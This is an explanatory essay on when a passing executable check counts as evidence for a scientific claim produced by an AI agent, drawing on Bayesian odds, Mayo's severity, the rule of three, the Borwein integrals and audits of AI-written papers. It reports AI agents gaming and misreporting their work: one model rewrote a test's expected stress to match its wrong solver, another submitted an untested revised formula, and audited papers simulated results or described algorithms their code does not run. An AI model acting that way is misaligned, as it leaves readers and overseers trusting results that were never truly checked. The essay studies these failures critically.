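# When an executable check is real evidence for a scientific claim an AI makes

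## Claims that come with a program to check them

A scientific claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, for example that a drug lowers blood pressure by a certain amount, that a steel plate bends a certain number of millimetres under a load, or that an equation has no solution in whole numbers. Many such claims now come with a check, a program that runs on the claim or the result behind it and returns pass or fail. Engineers and data analysts have long written checks for their own work, but AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the output) now produce the claim, the code behind it and the check together, often in a single session. A pass can be strong evidence for the claim or no evidence at all, and the word "verified" doesn't show which.

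### Two scripts for one claim

Take an invented clinical trial with 40 treated patients, each of whom has one symptom score. The report on the trial contains the claim "the treated group's mean is 12.4". An AI agent could deliver that claim with the following script, in the programming language Python:

```python
from pathlib import Path

Path("treated_mean.txt").write_text("12.4")

stored = float(Path("treated_mean.txt").read_text())
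assert stored == 12.4
print("verified")
```

This read-back script writes 12.4 to a file, reads the file and compares the content with 12.4. The `assert` line would stop the program with an error if the two differed, but they cannot differ unless the disk fails. If the true mean were 3, the script would still print "verified". It is an empty check, one that would pass whether or not the claim is true. Most readers would notice this in such a short script, but in a real project the line that stores the number and the line that compares it may be in different files, thousands of lines apart.

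A recount script for the same claim starts from the patients' records:

```python
import csv

scores = []
with open("raw_records.csv", newline="") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        if row["group"] == "treated":
            scores.append(float(row["score"]))

mean = sum(scores) / len(scores)
assert len(scores) == 40          # patients on the enrolment list
assert abs(mean - 12.4) <= 0.05   # the report rounds to one decimal
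print("agrees with the raw records")
```

Suppose the agent's original analysis silently skips two patients who scored 2.4 each. The other 38 patients average 12.4, while all 40 average 11.9. The read-back script passes, but the recount script stops with an error because it computes the mean separately from the analysis code. If it had loaded the data with the analysis code's own function, it would have skipped the same two patients, and only the comparison with the enrolment list would have caught the mistake.

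Rerunning the original analysis would not have helped. Reproduction means running the same code on the same data to see whether it gives the reported number again, and this code gives 12.4 every time because it always skips the same two patients. Reproduction can still catch other problems. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), a paper on service agreements for AI agents, comes with a command that compares 779 recorded data files with stored fingerprints, regenerates 13 outputs from them and compares each output byte for byte with the published copy. A pass rules out altered recordings and hand-edited tables. The check would miss a mistake in the code that turns recordings into tables, because both copies would contain it.

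A check can also stop short of reproducing the results. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026), a case study of a statistics project run largely by AI, a script compared 77 quantitative claims in the manuscript with the project's own stored result files, and all 77 matched. This kind of check catches numbers miscopied into the text, but not numbers that were already wrong in the result files. In that respect it is similar to the read-back script, though the project also included a separate audit of whether the written methods matched the code.

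In software testing, an oracle is the source of the answer that a check treats as correct. For the read-back script, the oracle is the claim itself. For a reproduction, it is an earlier output of the same code. For the recount script, it is the raw records and the enrolment list, which don't depend on the agent's analysis.

Every check still relies on assumptions. The trusted base of a check is everything that must be correct for a pass to mean what people take it to mean. For the recount script, this includes Python and its file reader, the script's dozen lines, the labels in the "group" column and the scores that somebody typed in. An error in any of them can make a wrong claim pass or a right one fail.

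### One author for claim, code and check

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that attempt the whole research process, from choosing a problem to finishing the manuscript. Of the 24 runnable systems examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run and test the result.

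*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes what is now the usual workflow, in which the agent that writes a program also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports that the work is ready. It adds that people reading line by line cannot keep up with the volume of code. *Science at LLM Speed* (2026) is an essay by a systems researcher who used AI agents to build a live song recogniser. The researcher once spent three months of full-time work building the prototype of a testing framework, and estimates that agents could now produce a first version of much of it in days, perhaps in one. The essay warns that when code, prose, caveats and charts arrive together, a reader can mistake their coherence for a sign that somebody did the empirical work.

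The essay's author calls a check independent only if it meets three criteria: it adds information that the process behind the result did not have, it can return an unfavourable answer, and that answer would reject a specific claim. The read-back script fails all three. The recount script adds the raw records and can return 11.9, which would reject the claim that the mean rounds to 12.4.

Machines increasingly do the reading as well. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) argues that when machines write claims and other machines judge them through prose, nobody can check any step of the loop. It proposes writing research arguments as programs instead. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that turns a research repository into a paper, works on a similar principle. Ordinary code decides whatever code can decide, and the agents judge the rest, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence.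 The paper says that "A number either recomputes or it does not". This is true, but the two scripts above show that the value of the check as evidence depends heavily on what the number is recomputed from.

The practice extends beyond AI research. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, an engineering method that divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics on them. The agents wrote solvers and tests for them, and some agents submitted wrong solvers that had passed their own tests.

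In pure mathematics, the checks are stricter. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a language exact enough for a machine to check, and the proof assistant rejects the proof if any step does not follow from what came before.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model, many with proofs in Lean (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 722 papers on 372 open problems (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), and OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. No community of mathematicians can read proofs that quickly. According to Leech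 and colleagues, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the theorems as written in Lean matched the problems they were meant to solve. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, came out in November as about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that it came with no human-readable paper.

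### From the claim to the reader's conclusion

Between a claim and a reader's belief in it lies a chain of steps, and the recount script has all of them in miniature.

| Link | In the recount script |
|---|---|
| Claim in words | "The treated group's mean is 12.4" |
| Encoding | "Treated group" becomes the rows marked `treated`; "mean" becomes the sum of their scores divided by their number |
| Expected answer | The mean of the scores in the raw file, and the 40 patients on the enrolment list |
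| Execution | Python runs one version of the script on one version of the file |
| Verdict | Pass if there are 40 scores and their mean lies within 0.05 of 12.4 |
| Reader's conclusion | The reported mean is right |

A pass can lose its meaning at any of these links, and strength elsewhere does not make up for the loss.

The wording of the claim may be ambiguous. If the two patients with low scores left the trial early, a statistician could defend 12.4 as the mean of those who completed the treatment and 11.9 as the mean of everyone assigned to it. A check tests one reading, and a reader may have the other in mind. Many claims are even harder to make precise. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) introduces ARATest, a tool that turns the relation asserted in a research claim into an executable test. It reached a decision on 40 claims, 16.5% of the total, of which 32 held and eight contradicted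 the evidence offered for them. Five of the 40 decisions relied only on summaries reported in the papers, so they tested whether the papers were consistent but did not check the underlying data.

Encoding turns the words into code, which can differ from the description without anyone noticing. In *Science at LLM Speed*, the author's method for studying musical improvisation expressly warned against cutting recordings at fixed ninety-second boundaries. The agents' first implementation used those boundaries anyway, and no part of the system reported the contradiction. Rerunning that code would only confirm its output. *Beyond the Text* (2026), a study of papers written by agents, points out more generally that re-execution can show that results reproduce but cannot establish that the code does what the paper describes.

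Proof assistants do not remove this difficulty. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns in its subtitle that a Lean pass does not guarantee that the formal text and the prose have the same meaning. Some developers at least make the encoding easy to find. AxiomProver, an AI system that Ono and Zhang describe in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), puts the formal version of the problem in one file and the attempted proof in another, so a mathematician can inspect the problem without first working through the proof.

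A test's expected answer may contain the same error the test is meant to catch. In one run that Hamdi and colleagues examined, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its solver and its tests' expected results, so the two agreed. In another run, the same model had the correct expected stress in its test, found that its solver's output differed, and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the wrong output. Both runs ended in a pass, but the second is more troubling because the test had exposed the error before the model changed the test.

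The simpler questions about execution are which program ran, on which data, and with what underlying software. In the same experiments, the model GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version without testing it. The tests did pass, but on a version the model had since discarded.

Sion and April compared tests written by the agent that built a program with tests written by a separate agent. Their harness, the program that runs the tests, called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including the correct reference version. Sion and April traced 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid to this defect. It came to light because a builder agent rejected the supposed counterexamples and named the cause. The harness was part of the trusted base, the software underneath the tests, and here its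 defect caused false failures. A harness that silently skipped tests would cause false passes, which an agent would have less reason to dispute.

The verdict depends on the rule that turns the program's output into pass or fail. If the claimed mean is 12.4, a margin of 0.05 allows for rounding, but a margin of 5 would accept any mean from 7.4 to 17.4. Hamdi and colleagues found a test written by GPT-5.6 Luna whose margin was larger than the displacement it was meant to check, so a solver that returned zero would have passed.

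Even when every earlier link holds, a reader can conclude too much from a passing check. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested a three-dimensional solver only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The solver passed, then failed on a distorted shape. The rules for labelling an agent's behaviour in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) count a narrow check as verification, but only of the property it checks. Even printing a file to look at its contents qualifies. Likewise, a pass from the recount script supports a claim about 40 numbers in a file, but not the claim that the treatment works, because the script uses no data on untreated patients.

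## When a passing check is evidence

A pass is evidence for a claim if true claims produce passes more often than false ones do. Bayes' rule puts a number on this. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a probability of 0.95 is odds of 19. In this form the rule is:

odds after a pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio

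The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if the claim is true, divided by the probability of a pass if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.5 before seeing the check's result, and true claims pass 95% of the time. The other 5% might fail because the program ran out of time. If false claims also pass 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the reader's probability stays at 0.5 after a pass. If false claims pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and a pass raises the probability to 0.95.

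| Belief before | Pass rate if true | Pass rate if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.68 |

A pass from the check with a ratio of 50 is the strongest evidence in the table, even though that check wrongly rejects half of all true claims. The pass rate of true claims cannot exceed 100%, so a large ratio requires a low pass rate among false claims. If 95% of true claims and 5% of false claims pass, the ratio is 19. Raising the pass rate of true claims to 100% increases the ratio only to 20, while lowering the pass rate of false claims to 1% increases it to 95. The last row shows that an implausible claim needs more evidence than a plausible one to be believed to the same degree.

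Bayesian statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) gives a conventional scale on which 1 to 3 is anecdotal evidence, 10 to 30 is strong and over 100 is extreme. The read-back script has a ratio of 1 because it passes whatever the number is.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that could have turned out wrong and refuted the theory. His counterexamples were Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis, whose supporters could adjust their explanations to fit any event.

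The psychologist Paul Meehl compared two weather forecasts for the coming month, one predicting rain on three days and the other predicting rain on the third, fourth and seventh. Van Dongen and colleagues put numbers to the comparison. A 30-day month has about 1.07 billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast is right for 4,060 of them and the second for only one, so a success for the second is much harder to attribute to luck. Similarly, passing a numerical check is stronger evidence when the margin is narrower, because fewer wrong answers fall inside it.

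The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed Popper's idea into a theory of statistical testing. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a claim: the claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test. For a check that returns only pass or fail, severity is 100% minus the pass rate of false claims, so the check with a 5% false-pass rate has a severity of 95%. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) states that a pass provides no warrant if the test would probably have passed the claim even if it were false.

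Severity depends on the claim as well as the test, and the same data test a bolder claim less severely. In an example of Mayo's, a water plant's cooling system leaks, and 100 temperature measurements of the discharged water give a mean of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, because water at 150 degrees would have given a lower mean about 98% of the time. The severity is 0.84 for the claim that the true mean is above 151, and only 0.16 for the claim that it is above 153.

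Even a demanding comparison can fail to support a claim if somebody built the claim to fit the data. John Worrall, another philosopher of science, defends a requirement called use-novelty, under which data used to build a claim cannot also test it. His standard example is light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits and forming bright and dark fringes. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the fringes. The theory then fits the fringes, but that fit by itself is no evidence that light is a wave, since physicists used the fringes to choose the wavelength. A prediction for a different experiment, made with that wavelength, does test the theory.

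Kimi K3 violated this requirement when it changed the expected stress in its test to match its solver's result, because the comparison could then no longer show that the solver was wrong.

Taken literally, however, use-novelty would also rule out the recount script, because the agent calculated 12.4 from the same patient records that the script reads. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, explains why some double use of data is harmless. Someone who measures a desk with a tape measure will report a length that fits the measurement, whatever the desk's length is. But if they measure carefully, the report will rarely be false. A procedure that often produces fitting but false claims would ruin the test.

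By this standard, the recount script is a severe test of the claim that these 40 scores average 12.4. But if the agent had searched dozens of subgroups until one looked good, the same records would be a poor test of a claim that the treatment works best in women over 60, because some subgroup will nearly always look good by chance.

### Checks written after the result

An agent often writes its check after it already has the result. Many Bayesians hold that the timing makes no difference in itself. They accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the rival hypotheses make those data. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". Van Dongen and colleagues agree that a Bayesian evaluation of given data is the same however severe the test was. They think researchers should consider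 severity when they design an experiment, by asking whether it is likely to give strong evidence and unlikely to give misleading evidence.

Mayo counts the procedure that led to a result as part of the evidence. The standard disputed case is a researcher who keeps collecting data until the average is two standard errors away from zero. Even if the true value is zero, this will eventually happen with probability 1. Mayo therefore gives the result little weight, while a strict follower of the likelihood principle treats the data as if the researcher had planned that sample size. An agent that keeps adding random seeds to a simulation until a difference looks significant is following the same procedure.

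Bayesians have a partial defence. If there are only two exactly specified hypotheses, both fixed in advance, and one of them is true, the probability that the data favour the false one by a factor of more than *c* is at most 1/*c*. A misleading ratio above 19 would therefore occur at most about 5% of the time. Mayo replies that real problems rarely have only two possible answers, and that a claim can easily beat one rival while others remain untested. For example, the recount script with a margin of 5 would pass a mean of 12.4 and reject a mean of 3, so a pass rules out a mean of 3. But the script would also pass 11.9, the mean that the agent's mistake concealed.

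The two sides disagree less in practice once the reader is clear about what the evidence is. Suppose an agent tries up to 20 different checks on a claim and reports the first that passes. If the claim is false and each check independently has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. If the claim is true, a pass is almost certain. A reported pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises a belief of 0.5 only to 0.61. A Bayesian who uses a ratio of 19 here has treated the reported check as if it were the only one tried. Mayo would object directly to the 64%, because it is the error rate of the agent's procedure.

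Some Bayesians would deal with such selection by lowering the claim's prior probability. Mayo rejects this because the selection weakens the test's ability to find errors and doesn't affect how plausible the claim was. Either way, the reader needs to know about the failed attempts. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) points out that Mayo's approach calls for an audit of the whole testing context, including what researchers leave unreported. For an AI agent, this would mean auditing the full session log.

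A Bayesian may also have reason to prefer a check written in advance. Patrick Maher imagined one person who predicts 100 coin tosses and gets the first 99 right, and another who sees those 99 tosses and then guesses the last. Both end up with the same list, but most people would trust the first person's prediction for the hundredth toss more. Getting 99 tosses right by luck is very unlikely, so the first person probably has a reliable method. Similarly, an agent gives some evidence that it understands the problem if it works out the expected stress before running its solver and the solver's result matches, but not if it copies the value from the solver's output.

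Under both views, a check written after the analysis can still be evidence. The recount script, for example, catches the same skipped patients whether the agent writes it before or after the analysis.

### The probability that a fixed program passes a false claim

Given the same file and the same claimed mean, the recount script always returns the same verdict, so its probability of passing a particular false claim is either 0 or 1.

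In a philosophical version of this argument, Ronald Giere maintained that facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied that a particular fact either refutes a hypothesis or does not, and that chance applies to the source of the facts, which could have produced different ones. Mayo likewise assigns probabilities to the testing method, not to a single result. For a check on an AI agent's work, the relevant source is the agent's whole process, including the errors it might have made.

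Suppose agents have produced 100 wrong means in trials like this one. In 60 cases the loading code skipped patients, in 25 the agent made an arithmetic mistake, and in 15 the raw file had patients' group labels swapped. The recount script catches the first 85 but passes the other 15, because it uses the same swapped labels and the number of treated patients is still 40. Its false-pass rate is therefore 15%, even though it is deterministic. If true claims always pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 6.7, which raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.87.

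Now suppose the script reuses the agent's loading code and omits the comparison with the enrolment list. It catches only the 25 arithmetic mistakes, so its ratio falls to 1.3 and belief rises only to 0.57. The ratio also depends on which mistakes the agent makes, so nobody can determine it from the script alone. Developers can estimate how well a check detects errors by planting known ones, and the fraction it rejects is its mutation score.

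*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) describes a narrower, rival approach in which a stated error rate refers to a hypothetical situation where every assumption of the test holds and only random sampling can mislead. This approach may suit a survey or a clinical trial, but it leaves out skipped rows and swapped labels, the errors that matter most for a fixed program.

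### Repeated passes and the rule of three

If two checks miss unrelated errors, their ratios multiply. Passing two such checks with a ratio of 19 each gives a combined ratio of 361, which raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.997. Running one check twice has no such effect. In the example with 100 wrong means, the 15 with swapped labels would pass the recount script every time, so the false-pass rate after ten runs is still 15%. Multiplying the rates as if the runs were independent would give about six in a billion.

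How much a second check adds to the first depends on how many of the false claims that passed the first would also pass the second. Most would if both checks read the same mislabelled file, or if their author misunderstood the problem in the same way both times. Even separately written programs can share errors.

When the trials are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of passes with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If *N* operations have gone by without the complication, and *N* is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*N*. The 3 comes from finding the failure rate *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failure in *N* trials. That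 rate solves (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, and for small *p* the solution is very close to 3/*N*.

A program that handles 1,000 random inputs without an error has a failure rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To lower this limit to one in a million, a tester would need about three million inputs without an error.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the tester draws them at random from the cases the claim covers, and that the check detects every failure. Agents rarely choose their test cases at random from that full range. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested its solver only on a cube aligned with the axes. Even testing a thousand random axis-aligned cubes would not have limited the possible failure rate for distorted shapes.

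The limit also depends on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failure has occurred. After 1,000 passes, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.19%. The paper recommends using what is already known about the failure rate, and cautions that a deliberately pessimistic limit can backfire when used in further calculations.

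Even a very low failure rate is not enough to establish many mathematical claims. A claim about every whole number is false if it fails for one of them, and no method of random sampling makes every whole number equally likely. People usually test the first few cases instead.

### The Borwein integrals

A series of integrals shows how misleading the first few cases can be. It uses the function sinc(*x*), which is sin(*x*)/*x*, or 1 when *x* is 0. David and Jonathan Borwein published these results in 2001, with each integral taken over the whole number line:

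∫ sinc(*x*) d*x* = π

∫ sinc(*x*) sinc(*x*/3) d*x* = π

∫ sinc(*x*) sinc(*x*/3) sinc(*x*/5) d*x* = π

The next four integrals, which add factors up to sinc(*x*/13), also equal π exactly. The eighth adds sinc(*x*/15) and falls short of π by about one part in 68 billion (*Integration by differentiation*, 2016). According to *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (Trizac, 2020), the change was noticed during benchmarking of computer algebra packages and was first attributed to a bug.

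A random walk explains why the pattern breaks. A walker on a line takes one random step for each factor after the first. The first step is equally likely to be any distance up to 1/3 in either direction, the second any distance up to 1/5, and so on. The integral equals π times the probability that the walker ends within a distance of 1 from the start. According to the online reference MathWorld, the longest possible steps up to 1/13 add up to 43024/45045, which is less than 1, so the walker always ends within that distance and the integral is exactly π. Adding the step of up to 1/15 raises the total to 46027/45045, slightly more than 1. The walker can now end more than 1 from the start, but only if all seven steps go in the same direction and are almost as long as possible. The probability of this is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹.

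Suppose an AI agent claims that every integral in the series equals π and supplies a script that confirms the first seven. The script passes every time it is run, although the claim is false. Adding the eighth integral would not help if the script allowed a margin of 10⁻¹⁰, because that integral falls short of π by only about 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The rule of three does not apply either, since the first seven cases are not a random sample. A case drawn at random from the first thousand would be a counterexample 99.3% of the time, though the script would need enough precision to detect it.

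Checking more cases to more decimals would catch this error, but others are harder to catch. *Surprising Sinc Sums and Integrals* (Baillie, Borwein and Borwein, 2007) presents related results as a caution against "over-extrapolating from seemingly compelling initial patterns". *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) discusses a sum and an integral of sinc products that are equal as long as the multipliers of *x* add up to no more than 2π. With the multipliers 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, more than 40,000 consecutive cases meet that condition. *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (2015) constructs a series whose distance from π/2 shrinks so quickly that a check with a fixed number of decimals soon cannot detect the difference.

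For the original series, a much better check adds 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on as exact fractions and tests whether the total is still below 1. It needs no margin for rounding and fails at the eighth case. But the agent would have to know why the first seven integrals equal π to write this check, and computing their values does not reveal that.

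## Checks that pass whether or not the claim is true

Rerunning the code behind a result tests whether the reported number came from that code, but it cannot show that the code is right. A rerun will usually not reproduce a number that was invented, mistyped, or left in the text after the analysis changed. *VeriLoop* (2026), which describes a checking tool for research agents, warns that agents often overwrite their raw logs and go on citing the old figures.

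### What reruns and code audits have found

The most detailed count comes from *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, which examines 144 papers written wholly or mainly by AI. Its coding agent treats each numerical result or figure label as a separate claim. The agent looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and any stored logs, and runs the experiment if reading them is not enough to reach a verdict. It gives each claim one of six verdicts, two of which (no code, and too little evidence) count as unverifiable.

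| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable | The code is missing or does not settle the matter | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the one the code produced | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |

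"Fabrication" is a broad term here, since it includes a formula that the agent simply got wrong.

Reproduction is best at catching fabricated results. Of the 206 cases, 86% contradicted the project's own stored logs or files. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file had 2.2.

Experiment fabrications were nearly six times as common, and a rerun would confirm many of them. In 45% of these cases, fixed or simulated values replaced part of the experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% and defined success as reaching the goal within a limited number of steps. Its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of counting successes, so every rerun would give a figure near 85%. A reviewer could find the problem only by comparing the code with the paper's definition.

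Human experts reviewed the 144 fabrications that the agent had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. They did not search for fabrications it had missed. When Chen and colleagues ran a different coding agent on the same 30 papers, it flagged 337 fabrications, and the experts confirmed 270. The agent used for the main study therefore probably missed many, and the overall fabrication rate of 21.2% is likely too low. The rate for individual sources ranged from 0.4% of claims for the newest research system to 53.6% for the worst.

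In *ScientistOne*, Google researchers Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test of reproduction on papers by five AI research systems, including their own. For 12 of each system's 15 papers, they ran the submitted program five times on the task's official evaluator and compared the results with the paper's main score. They excluded the other three because their task's score depends on the computer's speed. The allowed difference was 1% or three standard deviations of the evaluator's random variation, whichever was larger. Separately, language models judged whether each of the 75 papers described the algorithm in its code.

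| System | Score reproduced | Description matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (Google) | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the failed reproductions were more serious than others. In four of AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the paper quoted a score from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because helper files were missing, which is little evidence either way about whether the original score was real.

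A score can reproduce even when the paper misdescribes the algorithm that produced it. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but two-thirds of its papers described a different algorithm from the one in the code. The same thing happened once with Google's own system. The score reproduced, but the paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, and the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

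*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an audit that applies the same checks to every system, but Google's researchers designed both the checks and ScientistOne, the system that came first on all of them. ScientistOne checks its own drafts for the kinds of error that the audit looks for, so its lead may be smaller on errors that neither covers.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, also used AI to audit code. Its public list, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for an agent's audit of each codebase. In one of these audits, *Code Audit Report* (2025), Claude Code rated a submission as high risk. The submission had only a link to another website in place of experimental results, and it had no code to calculate the acceptance rates in the paper. Those gaps were real, but Claude Code also listed as a critical flaw that the code relied on GPT-5,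 o3 and o4-mini, which it said did not exist. OpenAI had released all three by then. An audit by a language model can therefore raise false alarms, so somebody has to check its findings.

Missing material often prevents verification, as in Chen and colleagues' study, where 28.8% of claims were unverifiable. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem. Authors list each experimental figure and table in the main text, along with the code that should produce it. An agent then runs what it can and reports which results remain unverified.

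### Errors that come back with the number

Papers by human authors often fail to reproduce too. SCORE, a project funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, examined social-science papers published from 2009 to 2018. According to The New York Times (2026), its researchers reran the original code on the data from 143 papers. About 9% of the results were completely different from those reported, about 14% were only roughly the same, and the rest matched.

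When the SCORE researchers had to write their own code, they obtained exactly the same result less than half the time. Rerunning the original code should match more often, partly because it repeats any mistakes in that code, which new code may avoid. But competent analysts can also make different choices, so the gap between rerunning and rewriting doesn't measure coding errors. In another part of the project, at least five teams analysed the data from each of 100 papers with their own methods, and all the teams roughly agreed with the original in only about 57% of cases.

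A comparison with other software can also miss an error. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports a bug in a program that had passed such a comparison. Researchers found the bug only when they ran the program on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers.

### Six ways to write an empty check

Suppose a program called `solve` calculates how far a beam, fixed at one end, bends when a weight hangs from the other. The correct answer is 5.0 mm, but an error in the program makes it return 3.7 mm. Each of the following checks still passes.

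The expected value may be a copy of the program's output:

```python
print(solve(beam))             # prints 3.7
assert solve(beam) == 3.7      # copied from the line above
```

Programmers write tests like this, called regression tests, to find out whether a later edit changes the answer. But a pass is no evidence that 3.7 was right.

The program and the expected value may depend on the same faulty code:

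```python
stiffness = bending_stiffness(beam)     # solve() calls this too
expected = weight * length**3 / (3 * stiffness)
assert abs(solve(beam) - expected) < 0.01
```

If `bending_stiffness` is wrong, both sides of the comparison are wrong by the same factor. This check is harder to recognise as uninformative because it contains a textbook formula.

A proof assistant can also accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended claim. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to translate a long proof into Lean. One step was to show that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a simpler matrix expression. An early draft defined the sum as that expression, so the equality held by definition and Lean accepted it without any proof about the edges.

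The margin may be too wide:

```python
assert abs(solve(beam) - 5.0) < 10      # an answer of 0 passes
```

Tests can also be too strict. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) discusses SciCode, a collection of research programming problems with numerical tests that scientists wrote. Experts who examined it found that some tests had margins so narrow that they rejected correct programs, while others were too weak to tell different outputs apart. No single margin suits every quantity, and a margin in millimetres means little unless you know how large the answer should be.

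The check may hide its own failure:

```python
try:
    assert abs(solve(beam) - 5.0) < 0.01
except Exception:
    pass
```

In Python, a failed `assert` raises an exception, so this code ignores wrong answers as well as crashes, though the author may have meant only to stop a crash from interrupting a long series of tests. Google's audit had a related problem. The evaluator gave a crashed program a fallback score instead of stopping, and this was noticed because the score differed from the one in the paper. If someone had compared two runs that crashed in the same way, the fallback scores could have matched.

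The test cases may be too easy:

```python
for beam in test_beams:
    assert solve(beam, weight=0) == 0
```

If a beam carries no weight, its calculated bend is zero whatever its stiffness, so testing a thousand more unloaded beams would not reveal an error in the stiffness formula.

Finally, the check may not compare anything:

```python
result = solve(beam)
print("Deflection:", result)
print("All checks passed")
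```

This script fails only if the program crashes. It would have satisfied the submission rule in one of the two set-ups that Hamdi and colleagues used for their engineering agents. Under that rule, an agent had to run some code before submitting, and its latest run had to finish without an error.

None of the six checks is evidence that the beam bends by the reported amount. Five of them support some weaker claim, even if only that the code runs. The script that masks its own failure doesn't support even that, because it passes when the program crashes.

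### 249 wrong solvers that their authors had tested

Hamdi and colleagues gave six models five attempts at each of their 17 finite element tasks in each of the two set-ups, 1,020 runs in all. In 94 runs the agent submitted nothing, nearly always because it had used up its budget. Of the 926 submitted solvers, 249 (more than a quarter) failed the independent evaluation. The agent had tested its work in some way in all 249 cases.

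The researchers read more than 20 of the failed runs to find out what had gone wrong with the testing, and drew up six categories of failure. Three language models then independently labelled all 249 runs, each of which could receive several labels. The models agreed completely on 104, and a fourth model decided the other 145.

| Weakness in the agent's testing | Cases | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
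| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| The tests checked only general properties | 175 | 70.3% |
| The solver and the expected answers shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the solver after testing and did not test it again | 15 | 6.0% |
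| The comparison was too loose to detect a meaningful error | 11 | 4.4% |

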